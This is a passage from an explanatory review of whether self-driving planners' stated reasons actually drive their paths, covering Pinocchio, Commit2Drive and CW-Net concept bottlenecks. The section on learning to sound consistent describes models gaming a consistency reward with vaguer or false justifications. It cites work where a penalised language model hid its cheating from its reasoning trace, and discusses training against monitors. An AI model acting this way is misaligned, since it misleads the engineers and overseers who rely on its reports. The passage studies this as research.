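Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to be most useful in rare situations. They used Gemini to add a hazard to the front camera image in 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Each model planned one path for the original image and one for the altered image. Gemini then graded whether the text named the hazard and a fitting response, whether the path changed in a fitting direction, and whether text, path and hazard all agreed.

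| Model | Text responds | Path responds | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| General model as judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5. With only 66 scenes, that is an increase from three scenes (4.5%) to five (7.6%), which could easily be chance. They note that all the models score low and the problem remains unsolved, and that none of the models was trained on generated images.

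Comparing the results across the Pinocchio row is more informative. The planner's path responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path reacted to the hazard although the text had not properly identified it. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between two runs. The rest must have come from the image without passing through a correct written reason, which is the kind of bypass that the five checks can't rule out. This is good for safety, since a car should avoid a cyclist even if its text does not mention one.

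### A decision the planner has to carry out

Zhang and colleagues began with MindDrive, in which a language model outputs a speed decision that selects one of seven candidate paths generated by a planner, one for each possible decision. However, on 86% of the frames they examined, all seven candidates amounted to the same manoeuvre, and the candidates for two different decisions ended only about half a metre apart on average, so the decision usually had little effect on what the car would do.

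In Commit2Drive, the language model outputs a commitment consisting of a decision (STOP, SLOW, KEEP or ACCEL) and a target. The target is a stopping distance for STOP and a final speed for the others. A fixed rule assigns one of the four decisions to any three-second path. The path is a STOP if its final speed is below 0.5 m/s. Otherwise, it is a SLOW if the speed has fallen by more than 1 m/s, an ACCEL if it has risen by more than 1 m/s, and a KEEP in all other cases. A path that goes from 8 to 5 m/s therefore fulfils the commitment "slow to 5 m/s".

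The planner receives the commitment through a small table that Zhang and colleagues call the Maneuver Bank. The table holds 64 learned numbers for each decision, and a network adjusts them for the target and the current speed v₀:

code = entry(decision) + ψ(decision, target, v₀)

A second network turns the code into a rough speed profile, and the planner combines the code and profile with its own internal state for the scene. The planner receives nothing else from the language model's decision step, so it cannot use an unstated decision hidden in that model's activations. It can still ignore the commitment, because its own state already contains information about the scene.

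Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that recorded driving alone cannot prevent this. Each recorded scene has one driver and therefore one decision. For any planner P that uses the decision, there is a planner P′ that ignores it and outputs what P would output under the driver's decision. The two planners produce identical paths on all the training data, so they have the same training error. A real network may still use the decision if it is easier to read from the text than to infer from the images.

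The remedy is to pair the same scene with several decisions, each with its own correct path. A program keeps the driver's route and changes only the speed along it. For a car travelling at 8 m/s, the SLOW version ends at 5.6 m/s and the ACCEL version at 9.5 m/s. The program discards versions that would hit another road user or break a traffic rule, for example by accelerating towards a red light, which leaves an average of 2.67 permissible decisions per scene. A planner that ignored the commitment would output the same final speed for SLOW and ACCEL, so its two errors would add up to at least 3.9 m/s.

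The training loss also penalizes a path that the fixed rule would assign to the wrong decision, with a safety margin of 0.3 m/s. Suppose the commitment is SLOW and the planned speed falls from 8 to 7.2 m/s. The fall is 0.2 m/s too small to count as SLOW, and the margin adds 0.3, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero if the planned final speed is 6.7 m/s or lower.

### What Commit2Drive guarantees and achieves

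When the model's own perception reports a red light for the car's lane, the program always removes KEEP and ACCEL from the available decisions, so the language model can't choose to drive on at speed. This protects only against red lights that the perception system detects. But Zhang and colleagues state that agreement between the decision and the path is learned and not guaranteed. The fixed rule could catch a mismatch while the car is driving, and an engineer could have the car reject such a path, but Zhang and colleagues did not use this check in their results.

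Zhang and colleagues measured how often the stated decision differed from the planned path in CARLA. On the same ten routes, the two differed in 1.8% of frames for Commit2Drive and 80.1% for MindDrive. On 219 routes, MindDrive's rate was 83.5%. MindDrive's rates probably exaggerate the contradiction, because Zhang and colleagues count "maintain moderate speed" as KEEP. In 63% of all frames, MindDrive's stated decision was to maintain a speed while its plan accelerated, but a car still below a moderate speed would have to accelerate to reach it. If decisions and plans are compared only on whether the car yields (STOP or SLOW), the mismatch on the ten routes falls to 18.8% for MindDrive and 0.8% for Commit2Drive.

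Forcing the decision to another value and planning again gives better evidence, because it tests whether the decision controls the path as well as whether the two agree. Commit2Drive's path followed the forced decision on at least 99% of frames for each of the four decisions, and MindDrive's on about 27% to 30%. Most of the difference came from training on alternative decisions. Without that training, Commit2Drive's path followed every forced decision on only 32.4% of frames.

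SimLingo, the model that CriticVLA outscored, had learned to follow outside instructions in simulated alternative futures and did so 94% to 100% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on it, forcing its own commentary to state a different decision, its path changed to match on only 32% of frames.

Even in Commit2Drive, what the car did differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames, compared with 80.2% for MindDrive on the same routes. Commit2Drive makes a new plan at every step, so it can replace "accelerate to 6 m/s" with "stop" before the car has gained much speed. By contrast, SimLingo's commentary disagreed with its own plan on 59.6% of frames but with the car's actual motion on only 19.4%. A passenger would probably find SimLingo's commentary more reliable than Commit2Drive's stated decisions, although SimLingo's words have less control over its plan.

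Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.91% of the 220 Bench2Drive routes, with a driving score of 78.50. MindDrive's published figures are 55.09% and 78.04, but it scored only 46.59% and 73.24 when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own computer. So binding the path to the decision did not make the driving worse, and may have improved it slightly. Commit2Drive's scores are for a version with additional reinforcement learning, while the 1.8% gap comes from the version before that training. The training changed how the model makes decisions but left the planner frozen, so the planner should follow decisions about as well as before.

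The commitments cover only speed. The navigation command determines the route, and Zhang and colleagues left that part of the planner unchanged. Their method therefore does not address mismatches like those between Alpamayo's stated and actual directions.

### Learning to sound consistent

A planner can earn Pinocchio's reward by changing either its path or its text so that the two match. The text is probably easier to change, because the reward for accuracy keeps the path close to the recorded one, while many different sentences can fit the same scene and path. If the planner changes only its text, its explanations will become more convincing, but it will still make decisions the same way.

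A planner could also pass more often by writing vaguer justifications. Under the labelling instructions of Foutter and colleagues, a justification that makes no specific claim about speed or direction counts as consistent with the path, so a planner could replace "brake to a stop before the crossing" with "proceed with care" and pass without driving any differently. Foutter and colleagues do not measure how specific the justifications were before and after training. In the hazard test, the Pinocchio planner's text responded to the hazard in 12 scenes, compared with 11 for the planner trained only for accuracy. This is slight evidence that its justifications did not become much vaguer, since a much vaguer planner would presumably have named fewer hazards.

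*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments on toy tasks in which penalizing a language model's final output also changed its reasoning. When the model was penalized for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, it stopped mentioning it in its reasoning as well. By the same mechanism, a carmaker that trained only the explanations passengers hear could affect the trace its engineers rely on.

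Google tries to avoid a more direct form of this pressure. It says in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. Pinocchio's verdicts are a training signal of this kind. Once a planner has trained on them, a high score from Pinocchio is weaker evidence than before.

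The comparison with driving has limits. The penalty in the toy tasks discouraged the model from disclosing something, while Pinocchio compares the text with the full path. A planner that writes "slow down" but plans to speed up gains nothing by leaving the manoeuvre out of its text, because the path shows it. Driving models' traces also contained few open admissions of shortcuts to begin with, because the models learn from reasons written by observers, who don't write "I always brake at junctions".

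The parallel is closer for the causes of a policy's actions, which Pinocchio cannot inspect. Suppose the policy that stops at every junction wrote, at a red light, that it was stopping out of habit. This would be true, but a judge that looks for support in the image would probably mark it down and accept "because the light is red". The reward would then favour the false reason, much as the penalty in the toy tasks favoured silence over an open admission. How often this happens depends on how many shortcuts a planner has and whether it could ever put them into words. Experiments on language models do not help estimate either.

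Commit2Drive is less exposed to the objection because Zhang and colleagues keep the commitment fixed when they train the planner to follow it, so only the path can change. They also freeze the planner during the later reinforcement learning, which prevents the language model from turning STOP into a signal for something else. The forced decisions confirm that the words control the planned speed.

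But "slow to 4 m/s" contains no reason, so Commit2Drive mostly avoids false reasons by giving none. Zhang and colleagues came closer to giving reasons in an experiment where a traffic-light rule and a collision rule issued commitments in place of the language model, without retraining the planner. In one set of runs, the rules issued the decision on 7,375 of 26,209 steps, and the path matched it on all but three of those. For the steps the rules decided, an investigator could look up which rule had acted and what the perception system had reported. For the other 72%, the record would contain the language model's decision but not what led to it.

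## Explanations that the decision must pass through, 2024 to 2026

Commit2Drive's planner learned to follow stated decisions, but it could still have bypassed them because it also received information about the scene. A concept layer prevents this by making the network derive its choice only from the scores of named concepts. The design comes from concept bottleneck models, which researchers had used for tasks such as identifying a bird's species from features like black wings.

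Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, put such a layer into the planner of a real car. They describe the layer, which they call the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

### How the original planner chooses a path

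Motional's experimental planner does not receive camera images. A separate perception system turns the sensor data into a list of road users, together with the map and the route. One network condenses this scene into a list of numbers, h, and another proposes 146 candidate paths. An encoder E then combines h with each path τᵢ, and a scorer R turns the result into a single number:

zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ), rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

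The score rᵢ estimates how closely path i resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what experts do instead of having a designer write one.

The last step is easy to follow, since the planner picks the path with the highest score. But the entries of zᵢ have no names, so nobody can tell from them why one path scored higher than another.

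### Replacing the scorer

Kenny and colleagues removed R and put two new parts in its place. A concept classifier C turns zᵢ into concept scores, and a new scorer R′ receives only those scores:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

Each entry of cᵢ stands for a type of driving situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A dashboard shows the concept scores of the chosen path as percentages. This model computes the action from the concepts, whereas Xu and colleagues' network produced its fixed list of reasons as a second output beside the action.

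The rest of the planner stays frozen while C and R′ train together. The classifier learns to match labels for the type of situation. The new scorer learns to prefer the path b that the original planner chose, with an error that in its standard form is

−log( exp r′_b / Σᵢ exp r′ᵢ )

The new scorer therefore imitates the old scorer, which had in turn learned to imitate people.

This example has two candidate paths, with invented concept scores and weights. The scorer multiplies each concept score by its weight and adds the results.

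| | Approaching stopped vehicle (weight 2) | Close to another vehicle (weight 1) | Close to cyclist (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Drive on | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

The car brakes, and the dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 70%. If the original planner also chose to brake, the training error is −log( e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1.0) ) ≈ 0.37, and further training would widen the gap between the two totals.

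An engineer can check whether the concept mattered by setting it to zero for both paths. The totals become 0.4 and 0.6, and the car drives on, so the concept decided the choice. If both paths had instead scored 0.7 on it, the totals would be 1.8 and 2.0, and the car would drive on, but the dashboard would still show 70%. The choice depends on the difference between the paths, which a dashboard that shows only the winning path leaves out.

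### How accurate the concepts are

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier learned from 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts, and recognises concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But the 2024 preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54%, precision of 23%, recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31 on held-out data.

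If a concept with exactly the average precision and recall truly applied in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them. But it would report the concept about 335 times in all, and about 258 of those reports would be false. The *Nature* version may have better figures, though its supplementary results still show classification errors, according to The Rundown's newsletter account of it, *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

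Kenny and colleagues tested both planners in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, and the results differed by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the best entries to the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak when starting from a stop. The new scorer was trained to match the original planner's choices and reached an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 on held-out data, so it presumably picked a different path in about one case in twenty.

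### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues then ran CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood why the car stopped.

The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone in one place, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped there. The speed and concept curves were almost the same with and without the cone. After alignment in time, the distances between them were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

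This is a proper counterfactual test, and it disproves the driver's theory, at least in the sense that the cone was not needed for the stop. It gives weaker support to the alternative explanation, that the concept caused the stop. The team changed the cone and not the concept, so the evidence for that explanation comes from the network's design and the timing of the peak. Setting the concept score to zero and letting the scorer choose again, as in the invented example, would test that explanation directly.

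In the second case, the car stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the score fell and the car set off.

According to a footnote in the preprint, the team used a variant of CW-Net for this case. Its concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner's own scorer, so the choice of path did not pass through the concepts. The explanation was introspective, since it drew on the planner's internal state, but it lacked the main design's guarantee. The evidence is therefore the driver's experiment. Moving the car changed its distance from the parked cars, its starting position and its set of candidate paths. The planner had a known weakness in starting from a stop, so any of these changes might have helped.

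The third case is the most important for safety. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver, who chose the speed at which to switch on self-driving mode, noticed this over time and began switching the mode on at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features to account for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system had overruled it and braked.

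The Rundown reports that the display prompted caution before investigators had established the cause. This is more accurate than MIT News's account, which says the explanations revealed the planner's faulty configuration. A reading below 1% could also have come from a poor classifier in front of a sound planner. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the training loss for rare concepts did not work. The driver was right to slow down in any of these cases, but an engineer would have needed the later analysis to know what to repair.

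### What the guarantee covers

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final scores depend only on the concepts. Tomov, a co-author at Motional, makes a stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), saying that the car brakes "because a given concept triggered it".

Stated exactly, the guarantee is that two candidate paths with the same concept scores must receive the same total:

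if cᵢ = cⱼ, then r′ᵢ = r′ⱼ

This holds whatever the network has learned, because R′ has no other input. Consistency training gives no such guarantee.

But the guarantee applies only to the choice among the candidates. If all 146 paths ended in a stop, the car would stop whatever the concept scores were, and the dashboard would still show percentages that seemed to explain the stop. This can happen in practice. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth track case because the fault was in the path generator, which the concepts do not explain.

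The guarantee also applies only while the planner controls the car. In the cyclist case, the concept scores described the planner's choice, but the backup system then discarded that choice. The display therefore explained why the planner chose its path but not why the car stopped.

CW-Net's concepts explain its own planner but may not explain the original. MIT News writes that CW-Net works without altering the original model, which is true of the frozen parts but not of the scorer. This is not a problem if CW-Net drives the car, but it is if an engineer wants to use CW-Net to understand the original planner. As with the three policies at the red light, two planners can make nearly the same choices for different reasons. CW-Net and the original share the encoder, so their reasons are probably related. Still, the original scorer could use anything in zᵢ, and a driving score within 1% does not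 show that it used those concepts.

Kenny and colleagues address the objection that an explanation is false if it cites a stopped vehicle when the road is empty. They reply that the explanation, though false about the road, is true of the planner, which stopped because it wrongly detected a vehicle. They also acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why the planner matched the scene to that concept. They propose adding specific training scenes as prototypes, so that the display could show which one the current scene resembles.

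### What else a concept score can carry

The reply assumes that the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" really represents a stopped vehicle. Researchers on concept bottleneck models have found that this often isn't so. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's score for it and Y the decision, task leakage means

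I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The score then reveals more about the decision than the concept itself would. In leakage between concepts, the score for one concept reveals more about another than the true labels would.

Suppose a planner learns from a driver who stops behind stationary vehicles and at every junction. Half of the scenes have a stationary vehicle ahead, a quarter are empty junctions and a quarter are open road. The network scores "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.9 when there is a vehicle, 0.4 at an empty junction and 0.1 on the open road. With a threshold of 0.5, these scores classify every scene correctly for that concept.

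Knowing whether there is a vehicle gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the driver stops. The score gives 0.81 bits, which is enough to predict every stop, because the driver stops exactly when the score is above 0.25. The additional 0.5 bits are leakage. At an empty junction, the car would stop with "approaching stopped vehicle" at 40% on the dashboard and no mention of the junction. The explanation would miss the cause of the stop even with the bottleneck intact and a perfectly accurate classifier.

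*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model from outside driving that classifies people as male or female. Its concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because this helps the classification. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that a leaking score can't be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present, although a driver would naturally interpret a percentage on a dashboard that way.

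CW-Net's structure makes some leakage likely. Its labels describe types of situation, but the scorer must choose between paths within one situation. If the concept scores described only the surroundings, all 146 candidates would get the same total and the planner could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also carry information about the path. Some of that information fits the concept names, since a path that swings wide is less close to the next vehicle. But the choice also depends on details such as how early and how hard to brake, which none of the three names above expresses.

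The reported accuracies also suggest that the concept scores preserve much of the information the original scorer used, and that their labels describe it only loosely. The classifier was right about the concepts 54% of the time, while the new scorer matched its target at least 94% of the time. If the new scorer could use only what the labels mean, that many errors should have made its choices worse.

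This gives the phantom stop at the cone a second possible explanation. Cars slow down in nearly every scene labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", so the classifier may have learned to respond to anything that calls for slowing down. The planner would then have stopped for some unknown feature of that spot without representing a vehicle. Removing the cone cannot distinguish this from a hallucinated vehicle. A better test would be to place a stopped vehicle where it gives no reason to brake, such as in a side road. A low score there would mean that the score depends on the need to slow down as well as on the vehicle.

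Engineers could also measure leakage directly. The method in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the decision and starts with the weakest. It then trains two simple classifiers to predict the decision from these concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the network's scores. If the true label for "close to cyclist" doesn't help predict a set of stops but the network's score does, the score contains information beyond whether a cyclist is close. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate measures for each concept and each pair of concepts. These could show, for instance, whether information about cyclists reaches the scorer through "close to another vehicle".

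Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a defect. A strict bottleneck works well only if the concepts are complete, meaning that once they are known, the input adds almost nothing about the decision. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete. In his tests on bird images, accuracy fell as the number of concepts shrank, and it fell more in the models that limited task leakage. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. To train models for this, he proposes minimizing their errors with all the concepts set to their true values. In his view, a model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its decisions, whether or not it leaks.

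That is a good defence of leakage for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but it is less useful to an investigator. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets the issue aside because it affects neural networks in general. In driving, the explanation should expose shortcuts such as stopping at every junction. Leakage also complicates the test of setting a concept to zero. If the concept's score carries information about both a vehicle and a junction, zeroing it removes both, and a change of path no longer shows which one mattered.

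### Helping people predict the car

Leaky concepts may still be useful to a driver, because a score that reliably rises before the car brakes is a warning whatever it represents. Kenny and colleagues ran several online studies to test whether people benefit.

In the preprint's study, 120 participants followed reconstructions of the three track cases from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the control group received a generic one so that both had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first theory, such as that the car had stopped for the cone. Average agreement was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the CW-Net group. The difference is 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

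However, the study measured belief rather than prediction, and Kenny and colleagues had chosen cases in which the display pointed away from the driver's error. A participant who reads that the car is approaching a stopped vehicle has an obvious reason to doubt the theory about the cone. An invented but convincing explanation might have lowered agreement just as much. A third group given such an explanation would have shown whether the concepts helped because they were true or only because they offered an alternative.

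The *Nature* version tests how well people can predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one online study had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed 99 participants who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a more demanding comparison than one with a generic text, because speed and steering already help people guess what a car will do next. Participants with concept explanations predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events, though neither The Rundown nor MIT News gives the size of the improvement. The Czech report *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, from Centrum.cz, says the benefit was largest where the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition.

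The team made the recordings for the 99-person study on public roads around Las Vegas, with a person driving the car. CW-Net was therefore not in control, and the study can't show whether the explanations help someone take over in time from a car that is driving itself. According to the project page, as reported by The Rundown, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested with one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios, and drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

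### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied the opposite case, good driving with a bad explanation. They made videos of a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a merge onto a busy highway. Each situation had three versions, with identical driving but different explanations from the car. The first explanation was correct. The second correctly described what the car was doing but gave a wrong reason. The third got both the description and the reason wrong.

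The 232 participants each watched nine situations in all three versions. After each video, they rated their comfort in relying on the car, their wish to take control, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving. Wrong explanations worsened all four ratings, and more serious errors worsened them more. Participants rated the car as a worse driver even though it had driven in exactly the same way. Errors did more harm in situations that people considered dangerous.

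The design may exaggerate these effects, because someone who watches the same drive three times with different explanations will notice the contradictions, while a passenger hears only one explanation. Many participants were also students, with an average age of 23.6. But the direction of the result is believable, because most people know enough about driving to recognize a reason that doesn't match what is happening on the road.

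Kaufman and colleagues count an explanation as wrong if it does not fit what happens in the video. By that standard, CW-Net's display at the cone was wrong, since there was no stopped vehicle. Passengers would probably have trusted the car less because of it, and rightly, because the planner was braking for no good reason.

In the cyclist case, by contrast, a justifier of the 2018 kind, given the scene and the action, could have produced "the car is stopping because there is a cyclist ahead". This explanation matches what is on the road, so it would have counted as correct in Kaufman and colleagues' study, and passengers would have had no reason to doubt it. The safety driver, whose display stayed below 1%, slowed down around a cyclist the planner was about to hit.
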